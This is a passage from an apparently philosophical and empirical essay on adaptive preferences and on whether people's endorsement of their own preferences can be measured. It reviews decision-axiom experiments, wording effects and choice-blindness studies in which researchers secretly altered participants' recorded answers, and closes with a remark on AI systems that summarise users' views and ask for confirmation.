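Bruckner could still be right about rationality. But even if Leela is making no mistake in wanting what she wants, it doesn't follow that her household divides its food fairly. *Disability, rationality, and justice* argues that a preference can be an unreliable guide to justice even when nothing is wrong with the person's rational capacities.

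### The dangers of trusting her and of overruling her

If the health visitor takes Leela at her word, nothing changes in the household and Leela stays underweight. Nussbaum objects to subjective welfarism, her name for the policy of treating all existing preferences as equal for political purposes. That policy would imply that the women near Mahabubnagar didn't need clean water as long as they weren't agitating for it. A government that followed it might do least for the places where deprivation had lasted longest.

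Overruling Leela also has disadvantages. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, distinguishes two ways a government could fail to respect her. The first is to force her to live by an official list of goods, which would prevent her from acting on her own view of how to live. Nussbaum avoids this by promising people only capabilities. The second is to leave Leela alone but refuse to recognise any value in her preference, which Terlazzo argues Nussbaum's account permits.

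A diagnosis of adaptive preference is also hard for the people diagnosed to dispute. Once officials have decided that a group's approval is adaptive, they discount anything its members say in favour of their lives and treat any complaint as confirmation. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to this response when it is given to disabled people who say that they live well.

Nussbaum rejects the opposite extreme, which she calls platonism, the view that people's desires are basically irrelevant to what is good. She thinks it matters that the women in Andhra Pradesh wouldn't choose to return to the way they lived before. John Stuart Mill also thought it highly relevant that people who have tried both liberty and its absence prefer liberty. By that standard Leela's approval counts for little so far, because she has known only one arrangement since her marriage. It would count for much more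 if she ate with the others for a year and then went back to eating last.

Khader warns against assuming that a woman like Leela has a wholly distorted outlook and considers herself worth less than other people. She may have struck a reasonable bargain among bad options. Perhaps her mother-in-law holds the keys to the grain store, and Leela expects to depend on her sons in old age. Eating last may then keep the peace now and give her security later. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) cites Khader's observation that women who seem to have internalised a sense of inferiority often compare themselves with their peers in ways that show a clear sense of self-worth. Leela, for example, might think she is the best manager in the village.

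When Leela tells the visitor that she approves of accepting her place, she may mean that the arrangement is right, or only that acceptance is wise given what would happen otherwise. The visitor would learn more by asking what would happen if Leela ate earlier, and whether she would do it if nothing bad followed.

The answers would also affect how to help. A course on self-worth would insult a woman who is already bargaining sensibly, and it could harm her if she acted on it while her mother-in-law still controlled the household. An income of her own would strengthen her bargaining position.

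### Whether adaptation is the problem

Dale Dorsey argued in 2017 that adaptive preferences are a red herring. He holds that if the usual examples are troubling, the reason cannot be that the preferences are adaptive, but he takes no stand on whether the examples are troubling.

The health visitor's concern depends on harm to the woman, whether or not she adapted, as two hypothetical neighbours of Leela show. One wanted to be a film star, saw that it was hopeless and is now content to keep a shop. She adapted, but nobody needs to worry about her. The other had plenty of food and a family that urged her to eat, but she took up severe fasting out of admiration for a saint and is now as thin as Leela. Her preference was not shaped by a lack of options, yet the health visitor has the same medical reason to worry about her as about Leela.

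In reply, *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues that some adaptation does involve an error of its own. A car buyer with a long commute ranks fuel efficiency above an elegant interior, then finds she can't get the efficient car. She now has a reason to buy the elegant one, but no reason to decide that efficiency matters less, because her commute is as long as before. If she decides so anyway, she has revised her standards because of something irrelevant to them. Leela would make the same kind of error if she inferred from the empty pot that women need less food, but not if she knows exactly how much she needs and still thinks it right to go without.

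Even if Dorsey is right about what makes a preference bad, adaptation affects how much an observer can learn from someone's approval. Imagine 100 women who would go on eating last if food were plentiful and nobody objected, and another 100 who would stop. Suppose 98 of the women who would go on approve of eating last, and long habit has led 85 of the women who would stop to approve of it too. Before asking one of these women, an observer should put the chance that she would go on at 50%. Of the 183 who approve, 98 would go on, or about 54%, so hearing that she approves barely changes the estimate. Of the 17 who disapprove, 15 would stop, or about 88%.

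These invented numbers show how a complaint can be much more informative than an approval when most people have adapted. If only 20 of the women who would stop had come to approve, 98 of the 118 approvals (about 83%) would come from women who would go on, and approval would be fairly good evidence. An observer therefore needs to know how often people approve of arrangements they would abandon under better conditions, and philosophical argument can't provide that figure.

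### How other people judge such a woman

Philosophers have mostly relied on their own intuitions about adaptive preferences. In *Adaptive Preferences*, Chakrabarty, Feiertag, McCallion and colleagues surveyed lay people about a woman who endures domestic violence, varying the cultural setting of the story. They asked about her attitudes, what she ought to do and who was to blame. According to one class of theories, a woman who accepts abuse is irrational, lacks autonomy or isn't acting in accordance with her identity. The respondents often attributed adaptive attitudes to the woman but tended to see those attitudes as rational, free and reflective of her identity. They also showed some tendency to blame her. Their judgements varied with gender and political orientation, but the researchers found no effect of the cultural setting.

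The study measured what observers think of a woman in a story, so it can't show whether a real woman's approval has adapted. Surveys that ask women themselves about wife-beating come closer. The study does count against any claim that ordinary people generally regard such a woman as a defective reasoner. The blame is harder to interpret. People who see her acceptance as free may find it easier to hold her responsible for what happens to her. If so, an observer could respect Leela's judgement and then conclude that her hunger is no one else's concern.

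## Experiments in which people judge their own choices

The respondents in that survey judged a woman in a story, but psychologists and economists have also asked people to judge their own choices, usually between gambles. Gambles suit this purpose because decision theory has rules, called axioms, about which choices are consistent with each other. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea breaks the axiom of transitivity, and an experimenter can point this out without saying which drink is better. The person can then decide whether to give up the axiom or one of the preferences.

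Her decision is closer to an endorsement than most of what researchers measure, because she approves or disapproves of a way of combining her own first-order preferences. It still differs from what the interviewer wants from Ruth, because transitivity restricts only the form of a person's preferences. Ruth could obey it and still scroll every night. These experiments show what people approve of when their own answers conflict, so any conclusion about approving of reading over scrolling is an extrapolation.

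### Arguing with people about a rule

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the independence axiom. It involves two problems, each based on a draw from 100 tickets. In the "sure money" problem, a person can take $500 whichever ticket comes up, or a gamble in which 89 tickets pay $500, ten pay $2,500 and one pays nothing. In the "long shot" problem, those 89 tickets pay nothing under either option, so she chooses between $500 on the other eleven tickets and $2,500 on ten of them. Many people choose the sure $500 in the first problem but the chance of $2,500 in the second.

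That combination violates independence. In each problem, the 89 tickets pay the same whichever option she takes, so they give her no reason to prefer either, and the other eleven are identical in the two problems. The economist Maurice Allais, who devised problems like these, thought the combination reasonable because taking the gamble means giving up a certainty only in the sure-money problem. Leonard Savage made the same choices when Allais tested him, although they violated his own theory of rational choice. After thinking it over, he reversed his preference and concluded that he had corrected an error.

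In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. In one experiment, 29 people made hypothetical choices of this kind, read an argument against the position they had taken, and chose again. Few changed their choices, and breaking the axiom remained the most common pattern. In another experiment, people read an argument for each side before choosing, and also rated the arguments. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, call the result puzzling because participants found the argument against the axiom more compelling, yet most of them obeyed the axiom in the Allais problem. If approving of the argument for a choice counts as endorsing that choice, these people chose against what they endorsed.

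An experimenter who argues against a participant's choice also hints at what the participant should have chosen. When participants act on such hints, researchers call it an experimenter demand effect, which is closely related to social desirability bias. Slovic and Tversky's first design has some protection against this effect because participants who had obeyed the axiom also read an argument against their choice, so the hints favoured the axiom for some participants and opposed it for others. This works less well if one argument is more forceful than the other, and nobody knows how the two compare.

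Experimenters may influence people's judgments more in conversation than in writing. In 1968 MacCrimmon discussed five rules of decision theory with business executives for about half an hour, and most of their choices either fitted the rules from the start or came to fit them. Several later researchers worried that he had unintentionally steered the executives. The independence rule wins less acceptance when the arguments for it are written. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites two recent, larger experiments in which people again kept breaking the rule after reading the case for it.

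### Adopting a rule before breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let people commit themselves to rules in advance rather than arguing with them. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries paying between $0 and $30. One diagram showed that a person who picks black from black, grey and white will also pick black from black and grey, a rule economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Participants decided whether to let the rule make such choices for them or choose for themselves, and their decision could affect how much money they earned.

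On average, about 85% of participants adopted each of the six axioms, which included transitivity, independence and a rule against taking a lottery that is plainly worse than another. Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which Nielsen and Rehbeck had taken from earlier studies because people tend to break axioms on them. People who had adopted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had not adopted it, a difference that chance could explain. Approving of a rule therefore did not predict whether a person followed it.

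At the end, participants saw each rule they had broken beside the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of these conflicts, and dropped the rule and kept their choices in only 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck infer that the choices participants changed to fit a rule had been mistakes by the participants' own standards.

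But someone who shows a person her conflicting answers side by side seems to want her to do something about them. To guard against this, Nielsen and Rehbeck described the conflicts in neutral language, told participants that there were no right or wrong answers, and let them restore consistency either by dropping the axiom or by changing their choices. They also offered an opposite for each axiom. Under the opposite of transitivity, for instance, a person who prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* chooses *C* over *A*. Only about 10% of participants adopted these opposites, and participants were more inclined to drop them than the axioms when a conflict appeared. The table gives the percentage of conflicts that ended in each way, including those in a later online experiment with 500 people, which tested only independence.

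| What participants did | Six axioms, laboratory | Their opposites, laboratory | Independence, online | Its opposite, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47 | 20 | 31 | 31 |
| Dropped the rule, kept their choices | 13 | 35 | 24 | 22 |
| Left the conflict alone | 37 | 33 | 40 | 41 |
| Anything else | 3 | 11 | 5 | 6 |

The opposites are a good control for people who would accept any rule an experimenter offered, but a poor one for people who want to look sensible. Someone who wants to look sensible would adopt transitivity, refuse its opposite, and defend transitivity if her choices broke it, as most participants did in the laboratory. Payment gives her only a weak reason to be honest, because participants earned about $14 on average, half of it for turning up, and any single decision had only a small chance of affecting their pay.

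People left more than a third of the conflicts unresolved, which suggests that the pressure to be consistent was not overwhelming. But some of them may just have been tired. In a version of the experiment where participants had to pay $1 to make their own choice, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

The online results fit less well with the idea that people were correcting mistakes. Participants changed their choices to fit independence no more often than they changed them to fit its opposite. Those who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection, where people do better if they check their intuitive answers, changed their choices to fit independence more often (36%) than they dropped the rule (17%). Above-average scorers split about evenly, with 27% changing their choices and 30% dropping the rule. If careful thought led people to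 see the appeal of independence, the above-average scorers should have favored it more than the others did.

One participant told Nielsen and Rehbeck that the choices she changed to fit the rule were the ones that had troubled her most initially. She may have used the rule as a tie-breaker. If so, she constructed her original answers when asked, without an existing preference that they could get wrong, and the same may be true of her revised answers.

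### How well the result holds up

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data rule by rule, allowing for the fact that each person contributed many observations. People still favoured the axioms over their opposites when they revised, but two of the six axioms accounted for the difference: transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. For the other four, Bayle and colleagues found no reliable difference. (For one of these, so few people had adopted the opposite rule that a real difference would have been hard to detect.)

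They then ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Participants who had adopted the rule and broken it revised their choices to follow it in 21% of cases on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. So the effect is real for this axiom. But the corresponding figures in the original laboratory data were 71% and 17%. A procedure whose results vary this much between settings is an unreliable way to estimate how many of a person's choices are mistakes.

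In the new experiment, 78% of participants adopted the axiom and 51% adopted its opposite. Since these figures add up to 129%, at least 29% must have adopted both, although the two rules prescribe contrary choices. These people may have misunderstood the diagrams or agreed to whatever they were shown. Either way, their approval of the axiom is little evidence of what they approve of, and nobody would have noticed the problem if the experiment had not included the opposite rule.

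It is unclear why people so rarely revise in favour of the independence axiom. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people reject the axiom on reflection, but also that they find it too complicated to notice when they have broken it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory figures seem to me to fit the second suggestion better.

A participant who had come to reject the axiom had good reason to drop it, since keeping it could give her a lottery she didn't want. Yet participants dropped independence in only 16% of conflicts and left 47% unresolved.

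In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory, 83% of participants adopted independence when it was presented as an abstract diagram, whereas Slovic and Tversky's participants mostly resisted it when it was presented as an argument about a particular choice. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that both approaches involve some "education" or "preaching". The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of this difference, but people may well approve of a rule in the abstract and disapprove of what it requires of them. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* uses Nielsen and Rehbeck's procedure to test whether the display of the lotteries affects which choices people treat as mistakes.

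### Showing people two versions of one choice

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students about specific choices rather than general rules. The students made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement and saw the same choice in several forms. For example, one form showed a 50% chance followed by another 50% chance, while another showed a single 25% chance. In one such pair, 25% of students picked a given option in the two-step form and 43% in the one-step form. This is a framing effect on a first-order preference.

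The students then saw pairs of their own choices and said whether it made sense for the two to be the same or different. Students who said "the same" could pick which choice to keep, or change their minds and leave both as they were. Of the 596 students, 237 came back two to four weeks later and repeated the whole procedure. These students' choices had 22.4% of the possible inconsistencies at the start of the first session and 8.4% by the end of the second.

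Benjamin and colleagues concede that any procedure of this kind creates some demand effect. As a check, they included pairs that the student had already answered consistently, which made up about half of the total. Students revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs and 1.9% of the consistent ones, so they weren't changing their answers merely because someone had asked again. But a student who thought the researchers wanted consistency would also have left the consistent pairs alone. The objection concerned the inconsistent pairs, and for those the check can't distinguish a wish to please from a change of mind.

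Other results from the study give more direct evidence on whether students changed their choices to please the researchers. One requirement was that a student make the same later choice whether or not she had first turned down a safe option. Students broke this requirement 13.9% of the time at the start and 14.2% at the end. If they had been resolving every conflict to please the researchers, this rate should have fallen as the rates for the other requirements did.

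A student who was only tidying up might also tidy up differently on each visit. Between the two sessions, 68.1% of the students' initial choices matched, compared with 72.2% of their final choices. Revision did bring them closer to something stable, then, but only by about four percentage points. (Most students faced different sums of money the second time, so some of the remaining mismatch may be reasonable. Among those who faced the same sums, the match rose from 72.5% to 77.7%.)

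Benjamin and colleagues also asked students why they had revised their choices. About 1% said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted, though students who did this may be unlikely to admit it to the experimenters. In 45.7% of cases students said they had made a mistake the first time, and in another 38.4% they picked the statement "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want."

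Benjamin and colleagues take this last group to have understood their preferences better after deliberating. Read literally, however, the statement describes an induced change. If the interviewer showed Ruth a list of her evenings beside her remarks about books, and she then said that the questions had changed what she wanted, we would hesitate to call her new answer the one she had held all along. It might still be a better answer. (Experiments that give people false feedback about their own answers test more directly how easily this can happen.)

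### Order, examples and comparisons

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment everyone adopted rules first and chose lotteries afterwards, so the results can't show whether people would have approved of the same rules just after making 33 choices. Evidence from first-order preferences suggests that order can matter. *Order Effects in Eliciting Preferences* (Kopsacheilis and Goerg, 2023) reports three preregistered studies with 1,000 people each. Participants described how willing they were to take risks, wait for a benefit and give to charity, and made choices about money that measured the same three things. Half described themselves first, and the other half chose first.

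When the choices were hypothetical, people who had described themselves first made more patient and more generous choices. With real payments, the order no longer affected choices about risk or waiting, but people still gave more to charity if they had first rated their willingness to share. A person who has just called herself generous may feel she has to live up to it, or she may have reminded herself of something she cares about. Ruth's answer could shift in the same way if the interviewer first asked what sort of person she is.

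People's descriptions of their attitudes to risk and waiting agreed better with their choices when they made the choices first. Kopsacheilis and Goerg suspected that the mismatch came partly from the general wording of the self-descriptions, since one person asked about risk may think of mountaineering and another of shares. When they reworded the questions to mention financial decisions, the order no longer affected this agreement for waiting and affected it less for risk. An interviewer could similarly ask Ruth about weekday evenings at home instead of about reading in general.

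People's approval of being influenced also depends on how the influence is presented. The usual examples are nudges, which steer people towards an option without forbidding the others, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out. In 2017 Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers reported that people judged the same kind of nudge more favourably when the example used to illustrate it served political aims they shared. Davidai and Shafir reported in 2020 that people's judgements of a nudge depend on whether they consider it alone or alongside a more conventional policy, such as an information campaign.

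These studies measured moral and political attitudes to policies, so they bear only indirectly on a person's approval of her own preferences. But a developer asks a similar question when he asks Ruth whether she approves of an assistant that steers her towards books. He has to choose an example and decide whether to mention a simple reminder as an alternative. In the lottery experiments, people whose answers conflicted could appeal to an axiom, but no axiom settles whether Ruth should judge the assistant alone or next to the reminder. Comparing the two gives her more information, but if she will only ever live with one of them, her judgment of it alone may be closer to how she will feel about it.

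A more direct test would ask a random half of participants whether they wish they preferred reading and the other half whether they are content to prefer scrolling. None of the experiments above did this.

### What to do with answers that depend on the wording

Suppose someone runs that test, and 60% of people approve of wanting to read when asked with one wording but only 30% with the other. The average, 45%, depends on which two wordings the researcher tried. The economists Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck developed a method for choices that vary with presentation, which focuses on people who would answer the same either way.

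No one has to answer twice for this to work. Call the wordings "warm" (60% approve) and "cool" (30%), and assume that nobody moves against the wording, meaning that nobody approves under the cool wording but disapproves under the warm one. Then:

1. Everyone who approves under the cool wording would also approve under the warm one, so 30% approve either way.
2. Everyone who disapproves under the warm wording would also disapprove under the cool one, so 40% disapprove either way.
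3. The remaining 30% approve only under the warm wording.

The consistent group makes up 70% of the population, and 30 of those 70 approve, which is 43%.

The assumption matters a good deal, since some people dislike a pushy question and may say no to the warm wording because it is warm. If *x*% of the population behave like this, only 30 − *x* approve under both wordings and 40 − *x* disapprove under both, so the approval rate among people who answer consistently is (30 − *x*)/(70 − 2*x*). With *x* at 10 this gives 20/50, or 40%, and with *x* at 20 it gives 10/30, or 33%. If *x* were 30, nobody would approve under both wordings. The two original percentages are the same in every case, so *x* can't be worked out from them. A researcher could look for contrary answers by asking some people both questions a few weeks apart, though they might remember what they said the first time.

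The 43% also does not necessarily apply to the people whose answers depend on the wording. They may, for instance, have thought less about the subject than the consistent people. If all of them would approve after thinking it through, approval in the whole population would be 60%, and if none would, it would be 30%.

One way to learn about people whose answers depend on the wording is to find something that makes answers steadier without changing what people want. Suppose that with an extra day to think, 55% approve under the warm wording and 35% under the cool one. On the same assumption as before, 35% now approve either way and 45% disapprove either way. Ten more people in every hundred now answer consistently, five approving and five disapproving, which hints at how the rest might split. But this inference works only if the extra day didn't change people's attitudes. If they spent it talking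 to a persuasive friend, the friend may have caused the five new approvals.

The method can't detect adaptation, because it changes the wording of the question but not the person's options. Leela would say she is glad not to mind eating last, and she would also deny wishing she minded, so she belongs with the people who approve under either wording.

In a village like hers, the method could even make matters worse. Some of the women whose answers depend on the wording may have begun to doubt the arrangement, perhaps because a sister in another household eats with everyone else. A researcher who set them aside would give more weight to the women who had adapted most completely.

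## Experiments in which answering changes later answers

A researcher who puts two wordings to the same people a few weeks apart assumes that the first answer does not affect the second. The Cornell students gave some reason to doubt this, since they often said the questions had changed what they wanted. But people may be poor judges of why their answers changed. Psychologists can test whether one answer affects the next more directly by showing a person a false record of her own answer, asking her to explain it, and seeing what she says afterwards.

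In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people photographs of two faces and asked which they found more attractive. The researchers then secretly swapped the photographs and asked people why they had picked the face now in front of them. Most people didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

### A questionnaire that reversed its own statements

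Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to fill in a survey on a clipboard, rating 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor e-mail and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

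The trick was in the paper:

1. A lightly glued slip on the first page carried some of the statements. Underneath it, the page itself carried the same statements reversed.
2. The participant rated the first page, folded it over the back of the clipboard and went on to the second.
3. A patch of stronger glue on the back of the clipboard caught the slip.
4. When she turned back to the first page, the slip stayed behind, and her marks now stood beside the reversed statements.

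A participant who had given a 9 to a statement that surveillance should be forbidden now saw her 9 beside a statement that the government ought to permit it. The experimenter asked her to read out and explain three of her answers, two of which had been reversed, and checked each one by saying "so you do agree that" and repeating the statement. Participants could easily object, because anyone can misread a form and the experimenters had promised not to judge or dispute anybody's opinions.

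Participants corrected a little under half of the reversed answers, and 69% of participants left at least one of their two reversed answers uncorrected. Hall and colleagues counted an answer as corrected even if the participant said only after learning of the trick that something had felt wrong. Almost nobody suspected that the survey sheet had been altered. People who objected assumed that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

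The reversals that people accepted were large, averaging 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Participants were more likely to correct a reversed answer the more extreme their original answer was, but they missed about a third of the reversals even when they had answered 1 or 9. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general did no better than the rest.

Three raters then read transcripts of the explanations without knowing what each person had originally marked. In at least one of the two reversed cases, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original view so clearly that all three raters agreed on it. The strength of the arguments also matched the false record. People whose marks implied mild agreement with the reversed statement tended to defend it mildly. Participants who had noticed the error but were too polite to mention it could have answered vaguely, so these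 arguments count against explaining the result as misreporting.

The survey measured moral attitudes, not people's approval of their own preferences. Its results apply to Ruth only if people hold their second-order preferences no more firmly than their opinions about surveillance. That seems plausible, since most people have had more practice stating opinions about the news than about their own preferences.

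### Whether the new answer lasts

Hall and colleagues revealed the trick within minutes, so they couldn't tell whether anyone's opinion had changed. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments at Lund University, with 140 and 232 people, that followed participants for about a week. They marked how much they agreed with 12 policy statements along a line on a tablet. The software then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved across the midpoint. Half the participants only read out each answer and said what it meant, while the other half also gave reasons for it. Anyone who disagreed with a displayed answer could mark the line again. Everyone rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later, and again about a week after that.

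Participants corrected about half of the alterations. When they accepted one, their later ratings moved towards the false answer. In the two experiments combined, the shift a few minutes later was about 20 points on a 100-point scale for people who had only read the answer out, and about 30 for people who had also given reasons. A week later the shifts were about 10 and 20. Some answers moved to the opposite side of the scale, as the table shows.

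| What happened to the answer | On the other side of the midpoint a week later, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The software altered it and the person accepted it | 41% | 47% |
| The software altered it and the person corrected it | 10% | 8% |
| The software left it alone | 12% | 17% |

The effect of giving reasons is uncertain. It appears only among the alterations that people accepted. Across all the altered answers, people who gave reasons shifted about three points further than the others, which could be chance in either experiment. Those who had to explain their answers also corrected somewhat more of the alterations (53% against 44% in the first experiment, 56% against 46% in the second), though this difference could be chance too. Having to explain may have prompted people with firmer opinions to object, in which case those who still accepted the false answer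 would have been easier to move to begin with. People who talked for longer about an accepted answer also didn't shift any further.

Oddly, the longer people took to correct the false answer, the more their later ratings moved towards it. Strandberg and colleagues suspect, from watching them, that some had begun to argue for the false position before rejecting it.

The persistence over a week also needs careful interpretation, because by the second visit participants had already rated the statements on paper, a few minutes after seeing the false record. Anyone who remembered that rating and repeated it was being consistent with an answer they really had given.

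In an earlier experiment with faces, the shift didn't last. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), Taya, Gupta and colleagues had 32 people in Singapore choose between the faces in 20 pairs and type a reason for ten of their choices. For five of those ten, the screen showed the rejected face as if the person had chosen it. About six minutes later, participants rated each face individually. Taya and colleagues made the ratings a separate task because earlier studies had always asked about the supposedly chosen face first, so someone who lazily gave the first face a higher mark would have looked as if she had changed her mind.

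People who had only chosen between two faces later rated the one they chose 0.68 standard deviations above the one they rejected. This gap was 0.91 when they had also explained their true choice, and 0.38 when they had explained a swapped face. So an interviewer who reports Ruth's answers accurately may still strengthen them by asking her why. But when 25 of the participants rated the faces again about two weeks later, the three gaps were nearly equal, at 0.54, 0.55 and 0.58.

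That is a small group, and people may care less about strangers' faces than about schools and hospitals. But the two studies don't directly conflict, because the shifts at Lund had already shrunk by a third to a half within a week and might have disappeared with more time.

### Why people trust one record more than another

The share of alterations that people catch varies a good deal. Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, approached people in New York in the week of the first 2016 presidential debate. Participants compared Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits by marking lines that had one candidate at each end. Meanwhile, the experimenter copied their marks onto an identical slip, but moved most of the extreme ones towards the middle, and then pasted the slip over the original. The 69 people in this group each explained about three altered answers,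 and corrected only 12% of them overall.

One man had placed "experienced" 94% of the way towards Clinton, but the slip showed 59%. He explained the 59% by saying that both candidates were experienced in their own fields. The experimenter then added up each person's answers and told nearly everyone that most of their answers were "open-minded". Ninety-four percent of the participants justified that score.

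When the researchers repeated the experiment online, 405 people saw five altered answers each and corrected 41% of them. Strandberg and colleagues suggest four possible reasons for the difference. People know that websites can lose or garble answers, but they don't expect answers on paper to change. The online participants reviewed their answers silently, while those in New York had to defend them aloud, which may have committed them to those answers. The online study also took place only days before the election, when more people may have made up their minds. Finally, its instructions asked people to check their answers in case the order of the questions had influenced them. Because the two studies differed in all these ways at once, nobody can tell which differences mattered.

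The 12% is also not directly comparable with the correction rates of about half in Sweden, where the researchers had reversed people's opinions. Most of the New York alterations were milder. The experimenter moved an average of 8.5 answers per person, and only about 3.6 of those went from favouring a candidate to the neutral band. Some participants may also have justified their score because "open-minded" is a compliment. Strandberg and colleagues concede that people might have reacted differently to being called "wishy-washy".

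The altered answers didn't affect what people thought of the candidates overall, either. In New York, people who had seen altered answers rated the two candidates' competence much as the control group did. Among online participants, the groups didn't differ reliably in which candidate they favoured. Ruth might likewise agree that she was open-minded about screens and still feel the same about her evenings.

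### Choosing and arguing without a false record

Most people who ask about preferences don't falsify the answers, so it matters whether answering changes people's preferences when the answers are recorded accurately. For decades, psychologists thought they had shown that it does. They asked people to rate some objects, choose between two of them, and then rate them again. The chosen object's rating usually rose and the rejected one's fell.

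This design has a statistical flaw. Suppose Ruth gives two novels the same rating but likes one slightly more. She will probably choose that one and rate it higher the next time. Choosing it will seem to have raised her opinion of it, when the choice only revealed a difference that her first ratings did not show.

Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, avoided the flaw by settling in advance what people would choose. Some participants first chose between a lottery, *A*, and one that was plainly worse, for example because its larger prize was 20 pence smaller. For other participants, the alternative was plainly better. Almost everyone took the better lottery, so chance determined who had chosen *A* and who had rejected it. Participants then chose between *A* and a new lottery, *B*, where neither was plainly better. They did this for eight different pairs and were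 paid according to one of their choices, picked at random.

If choosing a thing makes people like it more, those who had chosen the *A* lotteries should have preferred them to *B* more often than those who had rejected them. In a preregistered analysis of 586 people, those who had chosen *A* preferred it in 6.05 of the eight pairs on average, and those who had rejected it preferred it in 6.02. A separate group who had never seen *A* before preferred it in 6.06.

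This is good evidence that merely choosing has little or no effect on preferences between simple gambles, but weaker evidence about preferences like Ruth's. The screen showed each lottery's prizes and odds, so participants didn't need to consult their past choices to find out what they liked. A person also learns nothing about herself from taking the better of two nearly identical bets, though she might from choosing a book over a phone, because she gives something up. Alós-Ferrer and Granic accept that choices involving a real trade-off could work differently, but point out that psychologists had claimed the effect for uninformative choices too.

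In the related induced-compliance procedure, people write an essay against their own opinion. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, acting against one's attitudes is uncomfortable, and people relieve the discomfort by changing the attitude. They should change it most when they felt free to refuse, since they can't then attribute the essay to the experimenter. Vaidis and Sleegers (2024) led a test of this prediction across many laboratories, reported in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. Attitudes did not differ significantly between people given more choice about writing the essay and people given less. But people who wrote against their own opinion changed more than people who wrote about something neutral.

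The result undermines the usual explanation and leaves open the possibility that arguing for a view moves people towards it. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Strandberg and colleagues raise this worry about such studies in general, because participants know that the position they are writing for isn't theirs. In the Lund experiments, people believed they were defending their own opinions, so they had less reason to suspect that anyone wanted to change their minds.

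Values, which psychologists define as abstract goals that guide a person across many situations, may resist this kind of influence better than opinions about policy do. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022), a review of experiments designed to change values, describes them as relatively stable but not immutable. Strandberg and colleagues cite some work in which drawing people's attention to the reasons for a value influenced them, and other work in which values changed slowly after major life events, or not at all.

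Even when a task designed to change people's values succeeds, a neutral question might not change them. A change in how highly Ruth ranks learning would also be only indirect evidence about whether she approves of wanting to read. The general principles in the park survey are more direct evidence, since people were not reliably better at noticing reversals of a principle than reversals of an opinion about the news.

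### No attitude, trust in the record, or a changed mind

The simplest explanation of choice blindness is that people had no attitude to begin with. On this account, they constructed one answer for the form and another for the experimenter, and had no existing view to check either against. Hall and colleagues resist this explanation because it would imply that about half of the Swedish public has no real opinion on the most prominent moral issues of the day.

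The Lund data give a better reason to doubt it. The software chose at random which answers to alter, so people would presumably have accepted changes to about half of the unaltered answers too. If people had been guessing on that half, half of those guesses would have landed on the other side of the midpoint a week later. That alone would have put 25% of all unaltered answers on the other side, but the actual figures were 12% and 17%. Some people may have kept their answers steady by remembering them. Even so, most seem to have had at least a leaning, though not one strong enough to make them object to a false record.

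A second explanation is that people trusted the record. Ruth cannot look up her opinion of surveillance, so her own mark in favour of it is decent evidence that she favours it, and in ordinary life such evidence would nearly always be right. Strandberg and colleagues favour an account of this kind and don't consider the behaviour irrational. It fits the finding that people who corrected the record hardly shifted, while the others' answers a few minutes later were roughly halfway between their original answer and the false one, as if they had given the two equal weight. It would also fit the higher rate of correction online if people distrusted the website.

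The third explanation is that people really changed their minds. The shifts that remained after a week and the essay experiments support this, but the results for faces in Singapore and the unchanged views of Clinton and Trump suggest that such changes may be short-lived or narrow. The second and third explanations can both be true of the same person, who might first trust the record and then persuade herself while defending it. To separate them, a researcher could reveal the alteration and then ask for the person's opinion again. Someone who had only trusted the record should return to her old view, while someone who had been persuaded might not. The Lund researchers revealed the alterations only after collecting the last ratings.

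Some people may also notice an error and keep quiet. In Singapore, 12 of the 32 participants pointed out a swapped face at the time, and another 12 reported something similar on a later form about problems with the task. Taya and colleagues warn that some of these later reports may have been guesses.

### When an elicitor summarises and asks for confirmation

Interviewers often repeat a person's view back to her and ask whether they have got it right, as do some AI systems that ask people what they endorse. None of these experiments tested summaries that contained honest mistakes, but the one in the park suggests that people may accept them. The experimenter there did something very similar by saying "so you do agree that" about opinions people had just rejected, and more often than not they didn't object.

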